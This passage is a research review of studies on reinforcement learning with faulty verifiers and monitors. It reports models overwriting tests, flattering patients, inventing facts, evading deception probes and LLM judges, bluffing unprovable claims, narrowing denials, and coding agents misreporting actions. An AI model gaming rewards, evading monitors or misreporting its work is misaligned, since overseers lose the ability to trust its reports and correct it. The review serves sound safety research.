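The argument fails when a detector's errors depend on how the answer looks, because the model can then change how often it is misjudged by changing its answers. Cai and colleagues tested a verifier that wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. After a small mathematics model was trained on its verdicts, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. When they adjusted the training for estimated error rates, accuracy reached 31 to 32%. That adjustment requires knowing roughly how often the verifier is wrong, which is hard to measure for false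 denials that leave no trace.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separated the kinds of error more cleanly. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems with known answers, adding one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. When every verdict was correct, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. An accepted wrong answer here corresponds to a missed lie.

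| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right value | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a particular word | Stops improving or collapses, depending on the word |

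When a verifier wrongly rejected correct answers, the damage was limited because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. Even a verifier that rejected every answer written in English only delayed their learning. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage because the models learned to produce the accepted mistakes. Within about 50 training steps, a verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. By then nearly every attempt received the same reward, so the models had almost nothing to learn from.

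A verifier's error rate before training did not predict how much harm it did in training. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right value, halving the accepted range, it made fewer errors at the start but led to worse final results. One-sided errors push a model steadily away from the right answer, whereas symmetric errors keep it nearby.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues used two properties of the pattern that the verifier wrongly rewards. One is how often it appears before training. The other is its conditional advantage,

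$$C_p = \operatorname{mean}\{\,w^*(y) : y \text{ shows pattern } p\,\},$$

where $w^*(y)$ is the weight that answer $y$ would get in training if the verifier were perfect. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because the verifier was rewarding behaviour that went with wrong answers. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage faded away, while rare patterns with a positive one became more common. A habit of concealment that also made an agent worse at its task might therefore fade, but one that accompanied good work could spread.

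Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. When training had stalled, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the wrongly rewarded pattern survived, because the models learned to combine it with correct work. The tasks were simple and the researchers designed the errors themselves, so it is unclear how often real verifiers' errors would cause a stall or a collapse.

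### Real monitors compared with simulated ones

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the comparison that Cundy and Gleave's experiment lacks. Wong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments where it learned to game its reward without being prompted to. In a programming environment, it could overwrite the tests that scored its solution. In a medical chat, it got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. When writing short biographies, it could raise its score by inventing facts, because the reward gave extra weight to detail. Each experiment used GRPO and ten random seeds.

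Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of real monitor in the programming environment. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and that they had trained on unrelated examples of deception. The second was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the written answer. A flagged answer lost 3.0 in reward, as much as a correct solution earned. Most runs still ended in gaming, which they define as either exploiting the tests more often than solving the problem or a collapse in answer quality.

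A further experiment replaced the real monitors with simulated ones, which were given the correct label for each answer, gaming or not, but returned the wrong verdict at random in a fixed share of cases. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed gaming at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

The payoffs explain part of this result. An exploit earns 3.0 for passing the overwritten tests and 0.5 for code that runs, a total of 3.5 before any penalty. An honest attempt earns about 1.55 on average, because the model was solving about 35% of problems when gaming began to spread. Wong and colleagues calculate the payoffs for the monitor with 90% accuracy. The other rows of the table apply the same calculation to each monitor's error rates before training.

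| Monitor | Gaming flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Reward for gaming | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Comparing accuracy is misleading because it combines false alarms with missed gaming. The judge's accuracy was 86% largely because it rarely flagged honest work, and it caught only two thirds of the gaming. The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy caught far more, so some of its advantage did not come from randomness.

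The judge worked no better than the simulated 70% monitor, even though it caught about the same share of gaming and raised far fewer false alarms, because its error rate did not stay fixed. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training as the model's answers changed. The simulated monitor's errors had no pattern, so the model could not find answers that the monitor was more likely to miss.

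Under the 70% monitor, gaming earns more reward on average than honest work unless the model solves over 60% of problems, so the difference in reward does not explain why the monitor worked as well as it did. Frequent random penalties may have slowed the model's learning of the exploit, much as random errors slowed learning in the arithmetic experiments.

Wong and colleagues also found that they could not identify the better judge by testing before training. Qwen3 235B and another model, GLM 5.1, had almost identical accuracy on the same test set and caught the same share of gaming. But when the two were used as monitors during training, models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate and GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

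A second judge may not catch what the first one misses. Three judges that played no part in the training were also 30 to 34% less accurate on answers from models that had learned to get past Qwen3 235B, so the judges evidently shared some weaknesses. An analysis of the answers linked the judge's misses to features of how the model presented its exploits. Some of these features became several times more common under monitoring, but each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so none alone accounts for much of the evasion.

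The model also gamed less when it could solve more of the problems honestly. Wong and colleagues replaced some of the programming problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in gaming fell from 100% to 60%, and gaming began about 70 training steps later on average.

### Stronger penalties suppress more and teach more evasion

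A monitor that rarely affects the reward does little to prevent gaming. To measure how much it does affect it, Wong and colleagues defined a monitor's dominance as its average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps:

$$D = \text{avg}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right).$$

The experiments varied dominance, $D$, by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for an alarm and how the monitor's score was applied. Higher dominance was associated with less gaming (correlation −0.65). When penalties were small or infrequent, the model learned to game openly despite occasional losses, without needing to evade the monitor.

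Higher dominance also correlated with more evasion of the probes, though more weakly, at 0.24 in absolute value. The way GRPO compares answers helps explain this. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem exploit the tests and the monitor flags five of them. The five flagged attempts get a weight of about −0.77 and the other three get about +1.29. Because the group contains no honest work to favour, the update reinforces whatever distinguishes the three undetected exploits from the rest.

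Something similar can happen before any gaming starts. On a hard problem, all eight honest attempts may fail and earn the same small reward, and the model would normally learn nothing from them. A monitor whose penalty varies with its suspicion gives each attempt a slightly different score. GRPO rescales even tiny differences into full-sized weights, so the model learns to reduce the monitor's penalty on problems it cannot solve.

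In the most extreme setting, where the suspicion-based penalty could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed. The models stopped trying to solve the problems and produced wrong or meaningless answers that the probe did not flag. A developer who looked only at the probe's flags would have concluded that the training was a complete success. Collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 training runs.

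Discarding flagged answers puts less pressure on the model than penalising them, because the model gets no signal that they were flagged, but it also deters less. Even when Wong and colleagues discarded every case of gaming and nothing else, four of ten runs learned to game. The remaining data still contained failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that had overwritten them unnecessarily. Training reinforced some of these, and overwriting tests became more common. A checker that only filters out proven false denials could likewise leave related behaviour in the data, such as unnecessary vagueness about which files an agent changed.

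In the medical and biography environments, Wong and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems, and either chose a more capable judge or discarded the answers that a probe flagged. In the medical chat, these changes together cut gaming by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut gaming by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe caught 68% of invented facts in its own test data but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged during training. The researchers could identify the loopholes in these environments exactly, so they had much more help than a developer facing an unknown blind spot would.

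### Whether penalties change a model's internal representations

A model can get past a probe without changing what it writes if its activations change. To measure this, Wong and colleagues give the same answer to the trained model and the original one, and call the difference in the probe's scores representation drift. In runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write answers that the probe already misjudged, and drift appeared only after gaming had become common.

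It is not obvious that an ordinary penalty should cause drift. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, the reward $R_\theta(y)$ for an answer $y$ depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, and the full gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla R_\theta(y)\right].$$

The left-hand term makes high-scoring answers more probable, while the right-hand term changes the activations so that the same answer scores better. GRPO computes only the left-hand term because it treats the reward as a number from outside the model. Any drift in the activations must therefore be an indirect effect of changing which answers the model writes.

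In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks where a model could pass the one visible test without solving the problem, and added a penalty from a deception probe. Their conference slides distinguish four outcomes: honest solutions, open deception, deceptive answers whose wording gets past the probe, and deceptive answers that get past it because the activations have changed. They found that activations also changed under reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward, whereas the evasive wording appeared when they added one. They conclude that changed activations may not be a major concern in reinforcement learning.

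Wong and colleagues say that their results contradict this earlier work, since an ordinary penalty was enough to produce drift in their runs. Two details support them. Drift was concentrated at the layer the probe read and at a nearby one, and it did not appear in an early layer. A general side effect of training would probably have been less localised. When they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, models still learned to game but drift did not appear, so gaming alone did not cause it.

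Differences between the two studies could explain much of their disagreement. Taufeeque and colleagues included models of 12 to 70 billion parameters, while Wong and colleagues used a single model with 4 billion. They also used different probe designs. The KL penalty may matter most, because Taufeeque and colleagues reliably obtained honest models at a strength of 0.1, and Wong and colleagues used 0.001. The two training systems may scale the penalty differently, but Cundy and Gleave's models also lied much more when the KL penalty was weak. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a heavier probe penalty and a stronger KL penalty both made honest models more likely. Wong and colleagues agree that heavier probe penalties suppress gaming, but in their runs with little KL pressure those penalties also increased drift.

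Drift can occur without hidden misconduct. Wong and colleagues describe one run in which a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them honest. The model never learned to game the tests, but its activations changed until the probe flagged almost nothing. This removed false alarms, which made the probe more accurate on that model's answers. In another experiment, they trained a probe on examples of gaming from three earlier runs. This probe suppressed gaming in seven new runs, but drift was at least as large as with the original probe. A developer who saw only that gaming had stopped would not know that the probe's readings had shifted.

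## Claims that no test can confirm, and reports whose scope the agent chooses

In Cundy and Gleave's dataset, the background to each question settled which answer was true, so a good enough detector could have caught every lie. Some claims can't be checked this way. A coding agent that reports "this program is correct" claims that no permitted input makes the program fail. This is an absence claim, like "I changed no files outside the repository". One failing test refutes it, just as one logged change outside the repository refutes the claim about files, but however many tests pass, the program may still fail on an input that nobody tried.

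In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what a model learns when reinforcement learning rewards claims that no test can confirm. In their programming task, the model reads a short Python function with its specification and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. A BUGGY verdict must include a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a checker confirms it by comparing the function's output with that of a correct solution. A CORRECT verdict needs no evidence and always earns the same reward. Hidden tests could have exposed every buggy function, but the reward doesn't depend on them, so each buggy function stands in for one whose bug a real set of tests would miss. Bottman and Oblomkov call a CORRECT verdict on a buggy function a bluff.

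### When a bluff pays more than a counterexample

Let $b$ be the reward for answering CORRECT and $r$ the reward for a counterexample that the checker confirms. Let $p$ be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker confirms, measured before reinforcement learning starts. A failed counterexample earns nothing. On a buggy program, bluffing therefore earns $b$ for certain, and offering a counterexample earns $pr$ on average.

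Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The group's average reward is $[kb + (n-k)pr]/n$. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the weights

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

The two weights have opposite signs, so on average every mixed group reinforces whichever kind of answer earns more. Honesty, which Bottman and Oblomkov measure as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, should survive when

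$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of their two code models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder that they had fine-tuned for the task, had a $p$ of 0.735. With $b = 0.3$, the reward for a confirmed counterexample has to exceed $0.3/0.735$, or about 0.41. If the reward were 0.3 for either verdict, the ratio would be 0.735 and training would favour bluffing, even though nearly three quarters of the model's counterexamples work.

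Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's average but do not divide by its standard deviation, although GRPO usually does. They calculate that dividing would lower the threshold on one of their other tasks from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77. They have not trained a model that way, so a developer using ordinary GRPO cannot assume the threshold is 1.

### The pull of programs that really are correct

The comparison above covers only buggy programs. Training also includes correct programs, for which CORRECT is the right answer. An update that makes the model output CORRECT for one program tends to make it do so for others.

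Write $h_i$ for the probability that the model calls program $i$ buggy and $p_i$ for its success rate with counterexamples on that program. For small updates, the average push towards BUGGY on a buggy program is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{buggy}} h_i(1-h_i)(p_i r - b) \;-\; s\sum_{\text{correct}} h_i(1-h_i)\,b.$$

The factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ is largest when the model is undecided about a program and zero when it always gives the same verdict, because only a group with both verdicts can favour one of them. The number $s$ measures how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate it from the model's gradients. Let $W_t$ be the total of $h_i(1-h_i)$ for all the buggy programs, and $W_o$ the same total for the correct ones. The push is then positive when

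$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t},$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the average of $p_i$ over the buggy programs, weighted by $h_i(1-h_i)$.

For the Qwen coder, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89 at the start, which gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.92. The weighted success rate was 0.67, a little below the plain rate. A counterexample would therefore have to earn about 0.86 for honesty to rise from the first step, roughly twice the 0.41 that the simple comparison requires. But $\kappa$ shrinks during training. Once the model reliably answers CORRECT for nearly all the correct programs, those programs stop influencing the updates, and the simple comparison with the current success rate applies.

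Between the two thresholds, an agent should therefore first become less honest during training and then recover. The table gives the coder's results after 100 training steps. Before training, the coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

| Reward for a counterexample | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
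|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

The run at a ratio of 1.25 fell to 0% by step 30 and was still at 1% at step 60. A developer who stopped it there would have concluded that the reward had taught the model to bluff permanently. The other code model, Phi-3.5-mini, also fell to 7% at this ratio but had recovered to 49% after 200 steps.

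To test whether the correct programs caused the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder at the same ratio on buggy programs alone. After ten steps it called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

#### Paying too much for bugs

Buggy programs also influence what the coder learns to say about correct ones. When the reward for a counterexample is very high, the push towards BUGGY can outweigh the correct programs' pull towards CORRECT. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate from the coder's gradients that this happens above a ratio of about 2.15, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.88 for a counterexample. Honesty rises from the start only when that reward is above 0.86, so only a very narrow range of rewards avoids both an early dip in honesty and teaching the coder to make false accusations.

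At a ratio of 3, both models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy. On a correct program, BUGGY earns nothing and CORRECT earns 0.3, so the models lost reward each time they did this. The simple payoff comparison cannot predict this error because it treats each case separately. A test that covers only buggy programs would also miss it, since both models looked excellent on those.

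Each code run used a single random seed, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The runs also narrow the threshold only to between 0.95 and 2, because those at 1.25 had not settled.

#### Harder programs

The success rate depends on the model and the difficulty of the programs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,046 programs submitted to a programming site. Each had passed all the standard tests before another user found an input that broke it. Bottman and Oblomkov's functions are only stand-ins for bugs of this kind. With tools for running its own tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B called 67% of the programs faulty and broke 31%, so about 47% of its attempts succeeded. By the simple condition, the reward for a counterexample would have to be more than 2.1 times the reward for an unchecked CORRECT. Claude Opus 4.8, without tools, called 76% faulty and broke 67%,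 which lowers the requirement to about 1.1 times.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the Qwen model for its verdict alone. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model learned to favour the verdict "faulty" without testing. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's unsupported claim was that a program had a bug, so a bluff need not be a denial. Deng and colleagues then set the reward for a correct verdict of "faulty" at only 0.05, rising to as much as 1.00 if the model included a working counterexample. In the main training run, the model's share of broken programs across their benchmarks rose from 41% to 63%.

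### An absence claim that can be proved

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments in Datalog, a simple logic language, where they could generate problems at will and check every answer exactly. Each problem consists of some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. The model has to output whether the goal follows from the facts and rules.

"The goal does not follow" means that no chain of rules leads to the goal. Unlike the correctness of a program, this claim has a short proof. The model lists every fact that follows, and the checker confirms that no rule adds anything to the list and that the goal is not on it. The list works like a log known to be complete. When training rewarded only valid proofs, whether they showed that the goal follows or that it does not, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest.

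To reproduce the problem with code, Bottman and Oblomkov then gave a reward of 0.6 for an unproved claim that the goal follows. Bluffing now meant claiming that a proof exists when none does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with proofs two or three levels deep, sometimes after extra training that raised $p$.

They counted a run as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more. Across the Datalog, code and abstention experiments, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs with a ratio below 1 collapsed, but some just below 1 survived.

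The models' activations still contained the information that the models had stopped reporting. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to predict from the activations whether a goal followed. In the ten collapsed runs on the easier problems, the same probe still scored a goal that followed above one that didn't in 92 to 99% of random pairs. But all the scores had shifted, and with its original threshold the probe misclassified most of the problems whose goals did not follow. A developer who relied on a fixed alarm threshold would have been wrong along with the checker.

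#### A checker and a lottery

Some runs survived below the threshold because the model got better at proving its honest answers. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. Under the lottery, an honest answer earned $r$ with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not its proof was valid. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the proofs improved.

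| Depth of proofs | $pr/b$ | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Two | 0.95 | 68 to 85% | 0 to 1% |
| Two | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Three | 0.92 | 20 to 47% | 0 to 0.2% |

In the nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the nine runs with the checker survived, and all nine with the lottery collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, the checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48% honesty while their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. That lifted the ratio above 1 while the model was still attempting some proofs. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the attempts have to improve before bluffs replace them. They found that the model skipping harder problems explained only about 1 point of a 12-point gain in validity.

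The outcome of a single run near the threshold is partly luck. At 0.93, the two checked runs were equally honest for 30 steps, and the one that later fell faster was the one that survived. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a model of the race to other runs and recorded its prediction for the harder problems at 0.92 before those runs finished. The model predicted a 4 to 13% chance of survival for each checked run, and none of the three survived.

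#### When the sure payment is for saying "I don't know"

A third task used school mathematics problems. A right answer earned the model 1, a wrong one cost it $\lambda$, and "I don't know" earned nothing. Raising all three rewards by $\lambda$ doesn't affect training with GRPO, because the group average rises by the same amount. After this shift, "I don't know" always earns $b = \lambda$, a right answer earns $r = 1 + \lambda$, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The model was right on a fraction $p$ = 70.1% of the problems it tried, so answering and saying "I don't know" have the same expected reward at a threshold of $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3.

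At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model declined only 1 to 3% of new problems. At four times the penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty for false statements can therefore teach a model to say it doesn't know things it does know, and an agent asked about its own actions could learn to give the same safe answer. But a guaranteed reward is sometimes useful. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one to teach models a safe fallback for tasks they would probably fail.

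### Paying generously first, then less

The race suggests a training schedule for a developer who wants to end with a low reward for counterexamples. The developer can start with a high reward, wait for the model's success rate to rise, and cut the reward once the current ratio at the lower reward exceeds 1. The correct cases will also have settled by then, so the model should avoid the early dip.

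On the easier Datalog problems, Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut it to 0.95. The new ratio was 1.06 when measured with the improved success rate, and the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. On the harder problems, 200 steps of rewarding only valid proofs raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs of the improved model ended between 78% and 82% honest, compared with between 20% and 47% for three runs of the original model at the same reward.

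The checker also matters during the generous phase. When Bottman and Oblomkov used the lottery for that phase, the model stayed honest but its proofs did not improve. After the cut, its honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

The researchers tested the schedule from only one generously trained model at each depth, and they did not test it on code. On code, the ceiling would limit how generous the first phase could be, because a ratio of 3 made both code models accuse correct programs. All the models in the study had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and none trained for more than 200 steps.

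### A true report about a smaller task

A bluff on a buggy program is false, even if no test shows it. But an agent can also earn an undeserved reward with an entirely true report if it can choose what the report covers. *Hacking or Just Failing?* studies this in the simulated order-handling task described earlier, where the agent must record what was delivered for each required order. The visible score is the number of orders marked complete divided by the number in the scope the agent submits, and the agent has a tool that can remove orders from that scope.

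In one scripted example with six required orders, the agent handles three and removes the other three from scope. It scores 3/3, or 1.0, and its report on the orders in scope is literally true. In another, the agent attempts all six, makes errors on three, and marks all six complete. It also scores 1.0 with half the work done properly, but its report is partly false.

Neither the score nor the accuracy of the report distinguishes these cases, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* labels them using a counterfactual score. It replays each recorded session, restores any removed orders to the final scope and recalculates the score. The score drops to 3/6 for the agent that removed orders and stays at 6/6 for the agent that made mistakes. This method requires a complete log and a fixed list of required orders, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

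#### What the monitors caught

The main test used 60 sessions by an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. No prompt had encouraged the agent to game the score, but it tried to in 14 sessions, either by removing unfinished orders or by marking orders complete without supporting evidence. In another 35 it failed without trying to game the score. Three language models judged the sessions from the full log and a list of the changes each action had made. One prompt for these judges named the two kinds of manipulation, while another defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. For comparison, a simple program judged the sessions using two rules, one for each known kind.

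| Monitor | Definition in the prompt | Gaming caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two named actions | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Effect on the score | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
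| Two-rule program | Not applicable | 14 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, the 8B model either missed most of the gaming or flagged most of the honest failures. Gemini separated the two better, although 14 cases are too few to say by how much. It also completed 9 of 10 ordinary runs of the task, compared with 2 for the 8B model. Giving the models more evidence did not reliably help. Without the list of changes, the 8B model flagged only 10 honest failures under the first prompt, and Gemini caught 11 cases of gaming under the second.

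The two-rule program did best because its rules matched the known exploits. In another exploit, the agent adds extra orders to the scope and completes them, so the unfinished required orders make up a smaller share of the total. Neither the rules nor any prompt mentioned this exploit, and the program caught no cases of it. Gemini missed all 5 cases in the initial test and all 25 in a repeat, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect. It mentioned the extra work in 82 of its 100 explanations in the repeat but did not treat it as manipulation.

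Given the log without the list of changes, the 8B model flagged all 25 cases and none of the 25 honest failures. But the reason given in every explanation was that the agent had removed required orders, when it had added optional ones. A reviewer who checked that reason would have dismissed the flags, even though they were useful here.

The study measured only detection and did not train any agents, so it does not show whether rewards based on such monitors would make either exploit more common. All the sessions with added orders came from one script, and the agents in the other tests were small.

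### What this means for narrowed denials

Narrowing a denial changes the scope of the claim, just as removing orders changes the scope of a score. If the coding agent's log shows no outside edit and there is no other record, an auditor using the three verdicts would rate "I changed no files outside the repository" as undecidable, but could rate as supported a denial that covers only the editing tool. A reward that favoured supported claims would therefore favour the narrower answer, even if the agent had written files elsewhere. To detect the change of scope, the checker has to compare the answer with the user's question, which does not require a complete log.

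Bottman and Oblomkov's condition suggests when training would favour narrowing over admission. A narrowed denial that the checker never questions corresponds to the sure payment $b$, and an admission earns $r$ if the checker can confirm it. An agent can name the file it changed, which should make its admission easier to confirm than the claims of a model searching for an unknown bug. The probability of confirmation, $p$, may therefore be close to 1, in which case the admission needs to earn only slightly more than the denial. If admitting a violation reduces the agent's reward, however, $r$ can fall below $b$, and better evidence would not make up for that.

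Truthful denials could have the same effect as correct programs. In most training sessions the agent may have changed nothing outside the repository, and rewarding its denials there could make it deny more often in the remaining sessions. This effect would be strong only while the agent still sometimes confesses to changes it didn't make. Nobody has tested this extension, and an important difference is that the models in the experiments judged programs and logic problems they had not written, whereas this agent would be reporting on its own actions.

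*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

Models trained to answer factual questions have changed the scope of their answers in both of these ways. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models that lost reward for errors learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers, much as an agent might drop unfinished orders. Rewarding answers for containing as many claims as the original model's made them longer again. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model raised its measured accuracy and level of detail by adding true statements that had little to do with the question, much as an agent might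 add optional orders. Its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's. A model trained with a reward for relevance instead of detail won 54.4%, and its accuracy was still 23 points above the original model's.

Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, can also do more harm after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated how much four kinds of misleading language reduced the value of an assistant's advice to its users. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 afterwards, when it was the most harmful of the four. These figures measure the harm when paltering occurs, not how often it occurs.

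## What records of deployed agents show

In the training experiments, the researchers set the reward and knew what had happened. Someone studying a coding agent at work can do neither. An ordinary session leaves only the agent's text and a log of its tool calls, and several research groups have compared the two on a large scale.

### Four claims about fifty-nine actions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* uses SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents in their own repositories. In 5,115 sessions there was both a final report and a log to compare it with. For a log $L$ and a report $R$, the study defines omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

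$$\text{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \text{some claim in } R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}.$$

Mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about 9% of what the agent did.

Most of this omission is ordinary summarising, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission of at least 0.93, even if every claim is true and the report leaves out nothing that matters.

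Omission also hardly depended on how the session went, and was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. The measure gives an unreported file search the same weight as an unreported deletion, so it doesn't distinguish a short report from a misleading one. About 0.3% of all logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, and leaving out one of those could matter more than leaving out fifty searches.

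The claims that no logged action supports come closer to false reporting. One agent said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log ended with a status check. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) after only reading files and inspecting automated test results. Some reports gave figures, such as 39 modified files, that nothing in the log could confirm. *Plans They Abandon* suggests that the agents may well have believed they had reached the state they described.

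The frequency of such claims is much less certain. A language model that compared claims with the logs found no support for 35.3% of them. But when a person checked 99 of the model's verdicts, the two agreed on only 56%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model accepted 67% of those claims, and the person accepted 36%. Because the model was too lenient, *Plans They Abandon* treats 35.3% as a lower bound and draws no conclusion from it. Treating it as a lower bound still assumes that the logs show everything done by the programs the agent ran.

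Absence claims made up 5.3% of all claims, or about one for every five reports. Agents volunteered these denials in summaries, not in answer to direct questions. The study counts a statement such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no log entry touches the file, so it would also count a false denial of an unlogged write as supported.

A report can also be wrong because it follows the agent's plan instead of what the agent did. In the 2,327 sessions where the researchers could compare the plan, the log and the report, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). An agent that planned to run the tests but never did might therefore report that they passed without trying to hide anything. Part of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined, though, because a report can score as closer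 to the plan than to the log only if the agent has departed from the plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log.

### What agents leave out but will say when asked

A short report does no harm if the developer can tell from it what to ask about. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader can learn from such a report. The study used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. These were not deployed sessions, but the researchers had the full recorded context of each run, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its tools.

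At four points in each task, a model wrote questions about what had happened so far, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A second model answered these 4,799 questions using different records, and the researchers also asked the agent itself the same questions.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
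| The full recorded context | 92.7% |
| The agent, asked directly | 93.6% |

In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent discovered that its change could cause a server error for some users after a password change. It never conveyed this in its progress reports. The problem also occurred in successful work. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, readers of the reports did 34.8 percentage points worse at the end than readers of the full context.

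Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to things that the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 42% and 34% to things that the reports left out altogether. A checker that only tests whether a report mentions an event would therefore miss most of the gap.

The agents' answers are the best evidence here against reading omission as concealment, because when asked, agents usually supplied what they had left out. But Xu and colleagues asked about ordinary progress and setbacks, not about violations that an agent might lose reward for admitting. They also kept only questions that the full context could at least partly answer, so no question covered an action that left no trace in that context. The 93.6% therefore does not measure how agents would answer questions about unrecorded actions.

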